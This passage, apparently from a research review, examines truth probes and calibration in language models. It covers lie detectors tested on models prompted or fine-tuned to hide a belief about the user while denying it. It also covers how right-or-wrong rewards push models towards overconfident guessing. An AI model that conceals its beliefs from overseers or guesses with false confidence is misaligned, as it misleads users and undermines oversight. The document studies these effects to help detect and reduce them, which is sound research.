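But one direction can separate true from false statements and also separate another pair of classes, even if the two signals are unrelated. Suppose ordinary truths and falsehoods have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while answers that keep the model's original view and answers that abandon it have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on the ordinary truths and falsehoods finds the direction (1, 0) and has an AUROC of 0.5 on the second group. The direction (1, 1) sorts both groups perfectly. An activation with 8,192 dimensions allows many such combinations.

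To look for domain-specific directions, the researchers removed the general ones from the activations and fitted new probes. Each new probe could still separate true from false statements in the domain it was fitted on, but was near chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased the information that distinguished true from false in one domain. Probes for the remaining domains still worked on their own statements, but transferred to only some of the other domains. So some directions work for several domains but not all.

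Steering along the general direction did slight harm, which also fits the idea that this direction is a combination. On 1,024 factual questions, it lowered the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by 0.07 on average. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 and mostly made the wrong answer less probable, but the direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual and sycophancy-related signals, and that only the specific directions affect the output. But the questions didn't include a user's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show what the general direction does when a user presses for a wrong answer.

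The researchers offer a geometrical explanation of when probes transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was a poor guide. It was near zero for most pairs, including the probes for definitions and for facts about the world, even though the first had an AUROC of 0.99 on the second's statements. They therefore used

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how much they vary together in each pair of dimensions. This predicted a probe's AUROC on new data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

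The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe sorts those data nearly perfectly, a second probe whose scores correlate with the first's must sort them well too. The researchers also report that the probes for sycophancy and ordinary truths were more similar in base models than in chat models. If they measured similarity with this formula, that result mostly repeats the AUROC finding.

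### True, false and neither

Most truth probes put every statement into one of two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class for statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate. They tested 16 models from four families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, including base and chat versions.

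Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reported in the abstract of their paper's first version that linear probes did better on chat models than on base models, and that some models trained with RLHF, or by imitating another model, might need non-linear probes. They dropped both claims from the abstract of the revised version (2026), where the main results are averages over all 16 models. The original claims are therefore weak evidence of a general difference. Even if linear probes do work better on chat models, post-training may only have moved true and false statements further apart, as it perhaps did in Du and colleagues' tests on cities.

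The third class bears more directly on what truth features mean. In the revised version, a statement counts as true for a model if the model's stored knowledge gives it enough support, and as "neither" if neither the statement nor its negation has enough. This definition is closer to warrant than to truth, since a claim and its negation can both lack warrant.

In the paper's tests, ordinary two-class probes often labelled the invented statements true or false with high confidence. The paper's own method looks at every token instead of only the last one, and fits separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The "true" and "false" directions were nearly independent, averaging 1.93 on a scale where 1 means that they lie on a single axis and 2 means that they are fully independent. Adding the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of random words, with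 a standardised effect of 0.44, compared with 0.16 for the difference-of-means direction.

This suggests that a low truth score can mean either that a model has evidence against a statement or that it has no evidence either way. The result doesn't show that the "true" direction represents warrant, because a model could represent truth with one feature and its own ignorance with another. Some of the result may also have a simpler explanation, since the "neither" probe may partly detect unfamiliar names like "Staakess". Real but obscure facts, such as the location of a village that few texts mention, would be a harder test.

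### When a probe disagrees with the answer

Probes and answers disagree in base models too, so preference training isn't necessarily the cause when a probe is right about a statement that a chat model gets wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied this disagreement in two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and a probe was right 88.6%. On a set of everyday claims, the figures were 50.4% and 71.0%.

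Liu and colleagues found that in most disagreements either the probe or the model was unsure, and that better calibration accounted for much of the probes' lead. A suitably weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed. They often found the probe confidently right and the model confidently wrong only on the everyday claims, and they thought a better prompt might change that result. The probes also had the advantage of many labelled examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets.

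Those models are far weaker than current ones, but studies of current models still need a baseline. A gap between a chat model's probe and its answers is evidence about post-training only if it is larger than the same gap in the base model.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests lie detectors on newer models and counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model represents it as false. The second condition matters for models that learned in training to assert a falsehood. If a model says the sky is green and has come to represent it as green, a truth probe that gives the statement a high score correctly reflects what the model represents.

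The researchers tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that they had prompted to lie. All four tended to work better in more capable models. They also fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions that conceal something. One version, for example, treats the user as a woman when it translates into French but denies having any belief about the user's gender. Its written reasoning states the belief, which is part of the evidence that the denial is a lie.

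The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read this reasoning, on the two models' prompted lies and on the fine-tuned versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
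| probe on the statement itself | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The statement probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance but its AUROC is not, which means that many of its errors come from a misplaced decision boundary.

These drops could have come from the fine-tuning or from the change in what the lies were about. To check this, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to hide a belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. The other two detectors did badly even on these prompted lies. The fine-tuning used edited example answers, without rewards from raters or checkers, so it doesn't show what preference training would do.

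### Reasoning-trained models

Probe results from base and reasoning models are also hard to compare because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its final activations reflect all that text. If a probe works better on those activations than on a base model's immediate answer, the extra text could explain the difference even if the truth feature is the same in both models.

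Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) shows that a probe's results can depend heavily on when during the reasoning it is applied. The researchers fitted probes that predict a model's final choice on multiple-choice questions, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and several smaller models trained on R1's solutions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best probes predicted that choice correctly 88% of the time, averaged over every point in the reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could often predict it well above chance from the start, when the written reasoning still gave little sign of it. On harder science questions, the probes and the written reasoning became more predictive together.

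These probes combined information from many tokens. Linear probes on a single token were right at most 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Most of the information was therefore not in a form that an ordinary truth probe can detect.

A good probe for a model's final choice predicts the wrong option when the model is going to choose it, so it tracks the model's answer rather than the truth. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 early on MMLU, once the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy. That shows only that the model had mostly settled on its answer by then. The study also has no base models for comparison, so it can't show what reinforcement learning changed.

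Bangera and Gupta's work on arithmetic mistakes comes closer, but it didn't include a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. A more direct comparison would run the same written solutions through the base model and through copies trained with either correct or random rewards. Researchers would fit a truth probe in the base model and apply it unchanged to the copies. The solutions should include wrong answers that the checker accepts, because features for truth and checker acceptance should differ on those answers.

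### Drift within a conversation

A truth feature's value for the same statement can also change without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes to right and wrong yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. As with Ying and colleagues' dishonest-person set, the probe had apparently captured which answer was appropriate as well as which was true.

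Lampinen and colleagues then fitted a new probe to data that included opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate right from wrong answers with or without the reversal. They replayed written conversations to the model and tested the probe at each turn. In one conversation, the assistant promotes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's scores stayed much the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

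In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The scores moved back and forth as the model switched sides. Stories on similarly strange subjects had much less effect, even when the model had supposedly written them. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations follow the role the model is playing rather than reflect a lasting change in what it believes.

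This is hard to reconcile with a feature that represents truth, because the facts about consciousness don't change with each speaker. A feature that represented "the right thing to say in this role" would be correct at every turn. This would be a form of assertability whose standard comes from the role instead of from texts, raters or a checker. The stable scores on science questions also fit this explanation, since someone who believes in chakras can still say that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

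However, the probe reads the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", where the model may also represent which answer it would give. So the reversal could come from a feature for the model's likely answer, while another feature still tracks the facts. The researchers couldn't test whether the direction they found causes the answers.

The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may depend on size. It may also depend on post-training, since developers train chat models to stay in the role of an assistant. Researchers could test this by replaying the same conversations to a base model and to the copy saved after each stage of training, because the model doesn't have to generate the conversations itself. If the base model's scores reversed as strongly, the feature would already have followed the role before training on human feedback.

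## Calibration before and after preference and reasoning training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers given with 70% confidence are right. Training after pretraining often changes calibration a great deal. This could be because a truth feature has changed, or because the readout now turns the same feature into a different level of confidence.

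### Measuring calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

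Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared differences between each answer's confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225. The table shows what happens if the answers stay the same and only the confidence changes.

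| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the confidences of 0.9 to 0.8 and those of 0.6 to 0.4 removes the calibration error but doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 also removes the error, since six of the ten are right, but then confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

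Researchers obtain a model's confidence in several ways:

- token probability, the probability the model gives to the words of its answer
- agreement, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer
- stated confidence, a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is
- probe confidence, the output of a classifier fitted to the model's activations

Measures of a model's confidence can differ widely for the same answer. If a model has just written two pages of reasoning ending in "so the total is 12", it will give "12" a high token probability even if the reasoning is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that token probabilities were badly calibrated for this reason.

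### Why predicting text favours calibration

Consider all the places in the training texts where a model gives an answer a probability of q, and let p be the share of them where the text continues with that answer. If we count every other continuation as one alternative, the average cross-entropy loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of the expected log loss is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)], where q is the model's probability for a prediction and p is how often that prediction matches the training text. The slope is zero only when q = p. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a prediction that matches the text 60% of the time, its loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the probability down towards 0.6.

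This explains calibration for single tokens, but a model can express one answer in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to meanings. They fully prove only one step, that a model is perfectly calibrated about its most likely answer exactly when no rule such as "whenever you are 70% confident, make it 60%" would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. To apply the rule, a model has to estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to be "Paris". This should be possible for short factual answers, but much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation that the model hasn't done yet.

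To test the theory, they had each model answer every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. When base models reasoned before answering maths problems, they became underconfident. On school maths problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 attempts.

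However, the "right" answer in this theory is whatever comes next in the training data. Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss Napoleon's height falsely call him unusually short. The model minimizes its loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7, which makes it perfectly calibrated to the texts. On 100 such misconceptions, its average confidence would be 0.7 and its accuracy zero, for an ECE of 0.7. Base models are probably well calibrated on ordinary factual questions because the texts mostly agree with the answer keys.

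A calibrated model can also produce many falsehoods. If the training texts never give someone's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over all 365 days, so any date it picks is almost certainly wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such errors in pretrained models to cases where nothing distinguishes facts from incorrect statements.

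### Preference training

The best-known early evidence that preference training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that the pretrained model was well calibrated on part of MMLU, and that RLHF made its token probabilities less so. They attribute the decline to the change in training objective. Pretraining uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The rewards used in reinforcement learning generally aren't proper scoring rules.

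The formula for preference training shows how a model can become overconfident even when raters reward accuracy. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its top answers a probability of 0.7, and raters prefer those answers because they are more often right. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, training adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 0.95. The answers are the same, so they are still right only 70% of the time. Nothing in this calculation requires the model's truth feature to change.

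Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an older open model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. Their theory predicts this difference because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. This comparison covers only one model lineage, but they also found that many other post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

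The damage to token probabilities may not extend to every kind of confidence. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, in which the confidence that RLHF-trained models stated was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Those models must have kept some information about their own accuracy that their token probabilities no longer reflected.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

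If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating after pretraining because most tests are graded this way and developers train models to do well on them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and several other widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

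Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of these existing tests instead of adding new tests for hallucination. One option is to give 1 point for a right answer, give 0 for no answer, and subtract t points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected score of a guess is p − t(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than t/(1 + t). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3 points.

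Training with right-or-wrong grading as the reward creates the same incentive. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, declining to answer four times and guessing four times, and one guess is right. Under GRPO, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. The four guesses average +0.38, compared with −0.38 for declining, so training makes guessing more common even though three of the four guesses were wrong. A truth feature could have correctly registered all four guesses as doubtful, but the model would have received no reward for declining on that basis.

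A right-or-wrong reward is also the same whether the model states 99% or 20% confidence in an answer, so it does not push stated confidence towards the model's real accuracy.

### Calibration after reasoning training

Reasoning training can still improve calibration. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared the stated confidence of models with the same base but different later training. The table shows three models with 32 billion parameters: an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and Skywork-OR1, which is the second model trained further with reinforcement learning.

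| Test | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, imitation | ECE, imitation and reinforcement learning | AUROC, instruction-tuned | AUROC, imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
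| FreshQA (facts) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Part of the improvement on maths comes from better answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 10% to 66% with imitation. The ECE of a model that always claimed 90% confidence would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.24 over that range. But higher accuracy can't explain the rise in AUROC, which shows that stated confidence became better at separating right solutions from wrong ones.

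On SimpleQA, accuracy stayed between 5% and 7% and AUROC barely changed, so reasoning training didn't make the model's confidence better at separating right from wrong answers about obscure facts. The ECE figures for the two factual tests leave out questions that a model declined to answer, and the instruction-tuned model declined far more often than the other two. The same was true at 14 billion parameters, where unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 103 after both kinds of reasoning training. The ECE figures in each column therefore cover different sets of questions for different models.

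Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models often stated confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and more reasoning made them more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. One model was 75% confident that the artist Jasper Johns had commissioned a certain work in 1961, when the right year was 1969. When asked to find flaws in its reasoning, it lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study didn't include the models' base versions, so it can't show whether training caused the overconfidence.

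Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect of training directly by applying GRPO to Qwen3-8B. The model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Across five maths tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But the error among groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (This can be larger than the overall error only if it averages over the overconfident groups alone, so some of the rise might come from mildly overconfident groups dropping out of the average.)

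One of their two theoretical reasons for overconfidence is that a right-or-wrong reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct solution. Spreading it over several correct solutions would score just as well, but the model would still become certain of its final answer. It may then stay certain on new problems that it gets wrong.

Training for accuracy and training for calibration can also push the weights in conflicting directions. Suppose an overconfident model is right on half its attempts at a problem, with confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 0.80. If training makes it right on 60% of attempts, the average rises to 0.82, because right attempts carry more confidence. Calibrating the model to its old accuracy of 50% would have required lowering the average. The conflict occurs whenever a model is overconfident and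 more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones.

However, the derivation holds the accuracy target fixed. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.10 and confidence by only 0.02, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. The conflict is therefore compatible with better overall calibration, which Ma and colleagues found on these tests.

### Rewarding the true chance of being right

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

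reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) in q, so the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. Declining to answer with a confidence of zero earns 0, so guessing still earns more on average than declining, provided that the model states a suitably low confidence.

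The reward needs the term for correctness. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.25 at best, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. A logarithmic penalty would also favor the deliberately wrong answer, even with the correctness term, because an honest 30% guess would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

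| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model scored as it would have if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, with an ECE equal to its error rate of 37% and an AUROC at chance. Its ECE on similar questions fell only because its accuracy rose. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. The Brier penalty largely solved the problem on similar questions, but only partly elsewhere. Damani and colleagues found that on unfamiliar datasets the model could still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

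Part of the gain came from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but the change in reward mattered much more. The analysis lowered the ECE of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B after training on maths. Right-or-wrong rewards reduced ECE on maths from 0.42 to 0.32 but raised it on other subjects from 0.34 to 0.48. ECE on other subjects was 0.22 with the Brier penalty and 0.17 with their own method, which also makes the model state its confidence in its reasoning. The method penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong, and any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right.

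These extra penalties change which stated confidence gets the highest expected reward. If both have a weight of 0.5 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model does best by stating about 44% confidence. The method therefore rewards slight underconfidence, which may help on unfamiliar subjects simply because models tend to be overconfident there.

Calibration rewards can also reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 40.0% with ordinary GRPO to 32.8% with the Brier penalty, though the average loss over five maths tests was under one percentage point when both models had to state their confidence. They avoided most of this loss by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128.

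### Probes on a forecasting model

If a model states too much confidence, its activations may still contain a better estimate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. They fitted probes to predict whether each forecast would turn out right. The probe they chose combined activations from many tokens at layer 21 of 36.

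On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. Yet the probe and the stated confidence had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758).

So the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated confidence did. Its probabilities were better calibrated because it was trained on the outcomes of past forecasts. Anyone with the same outcomes could correct the stated confidence by reading "93%" as "70%", much as in the second row of the ten-answer table. The result therefore doesn't show that the activations contained information missing from the model's answers.

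The evidence for that is stronger in other models in the study. In GLM-4.5-Air, a probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence, and it kept an advantage after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had revealed the answer's probability. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in AUROC was no longer clear after a similar check. On maths, a probe on a version of Qwen3-8B trained with Ma and colleagues' method had a higher AUROC than any other measure of confidence (0.929 compared with 0.865), but it was slightly worse calibrated than stated confidence that the researchers had corrected using known results (0.143 compared with 0.125).

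Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. A probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The probe can therefore help find influences that the written reasoning omits. The result also suggests that the probe partly tracks how strongly the model is committed to its answer, which is distinct from whether the answer is true.

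### What calibration shows about content

Calibration compares confidence with a set of labels, which need not record truth. A reward model's loss has the same form as the loss for predicting text, so training pushes it towards calibration to raters' choices. Similarly, under the Brier penalty, a model does best by stating the chance that the checker will accept its answer. If the answer key contains a misconception, the model maximizes its reward by stating too much confidence in the false answer.

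A feature calibrated to approval could also look calibrated to truth. Suppose it gives 1,000 ordinary answers a value of 0.8, and 800 of them are both true and approved while the other 200 are neither. On these answers, the feature is perfectly calibrated to both truth and approval. If it also gives 0.8 to 100 popular misconceptions, and raters approve 80 of them, it is still calibrated to approval but no longer to truth, because none of the misconceptions is true. As with AUROC, only cases where truth and approval differ can show which one the feature tracks.

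Even if a feature were calibrated to truth on every kind of question, that would not settle what it represents. Like a state trained on forecasts, a feature with a value of 0.7 could represent how well the evidence supports a statement, or it could represent the statement as true and be wrong 30% of the time. Calibration depends only on how often statements with that value are true, which is 70% in both cases.

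A feature can represent truth even if it is poorly calibrated, just as bathroom scales that read three kilograms too high still measure weight. The error can also come from the readout. Suppose a feature carries log-odds of 0.847 for a statement, a probability of 70%. If later training triples the weight that the readout gives to the feature, the log-odds rise to 2.54 and the stated confidence to 93%. The order of the statements stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. This would be rerouting, because the model has become overconfident while the feature has stayed the same.

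The equal AUROCs in the forecasting study fit this explanation, but the study did not compare the model with its version from before forecasting training. Ma and colleagues found that a separate confidence classifier worked poorly after GRPO, and concluded that training "significantly distorts the model's internal representation". But their classifier used statistics of the generated tokens instead of activations, so a changed readout could equally explain its poor performance.

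Damani and colleagues fit a linear probe to activations after training with right-or-wrong rewards. Its ECE was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55, so it had mostly learned the model's average accuracy. A full language model fine-tuned to judge the same answers had an AUROC of 0.66. But the probe read only the final layer, and Sarfati and colleagues found the most useful signals in the middle and later-middle layers of their model. Without the same probe on the base model, we can't tell whether training removed the information or it was never easy to read from the final layer.

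A better experiment would fit a truth probe to a base model, fix the conversion from its scores to probabilities, and apply both unchanged to copies trained with rater approval, right-or-wrong rewards and the Brier penalty. If the probe stayed calibrated while the model's stated confidence rose too high, training would seem to have changed only how the model turns the feature into stated confidence. If the probe became overconfident mainly about falsehoods that raters like or the checker accepts, the feature would have moved towards tracking what they reward. If it became equally overconfident about everything, training might only have shifted or stretched the activations relative to the probe, as may have happened with Du and colleagues' statements about cities.
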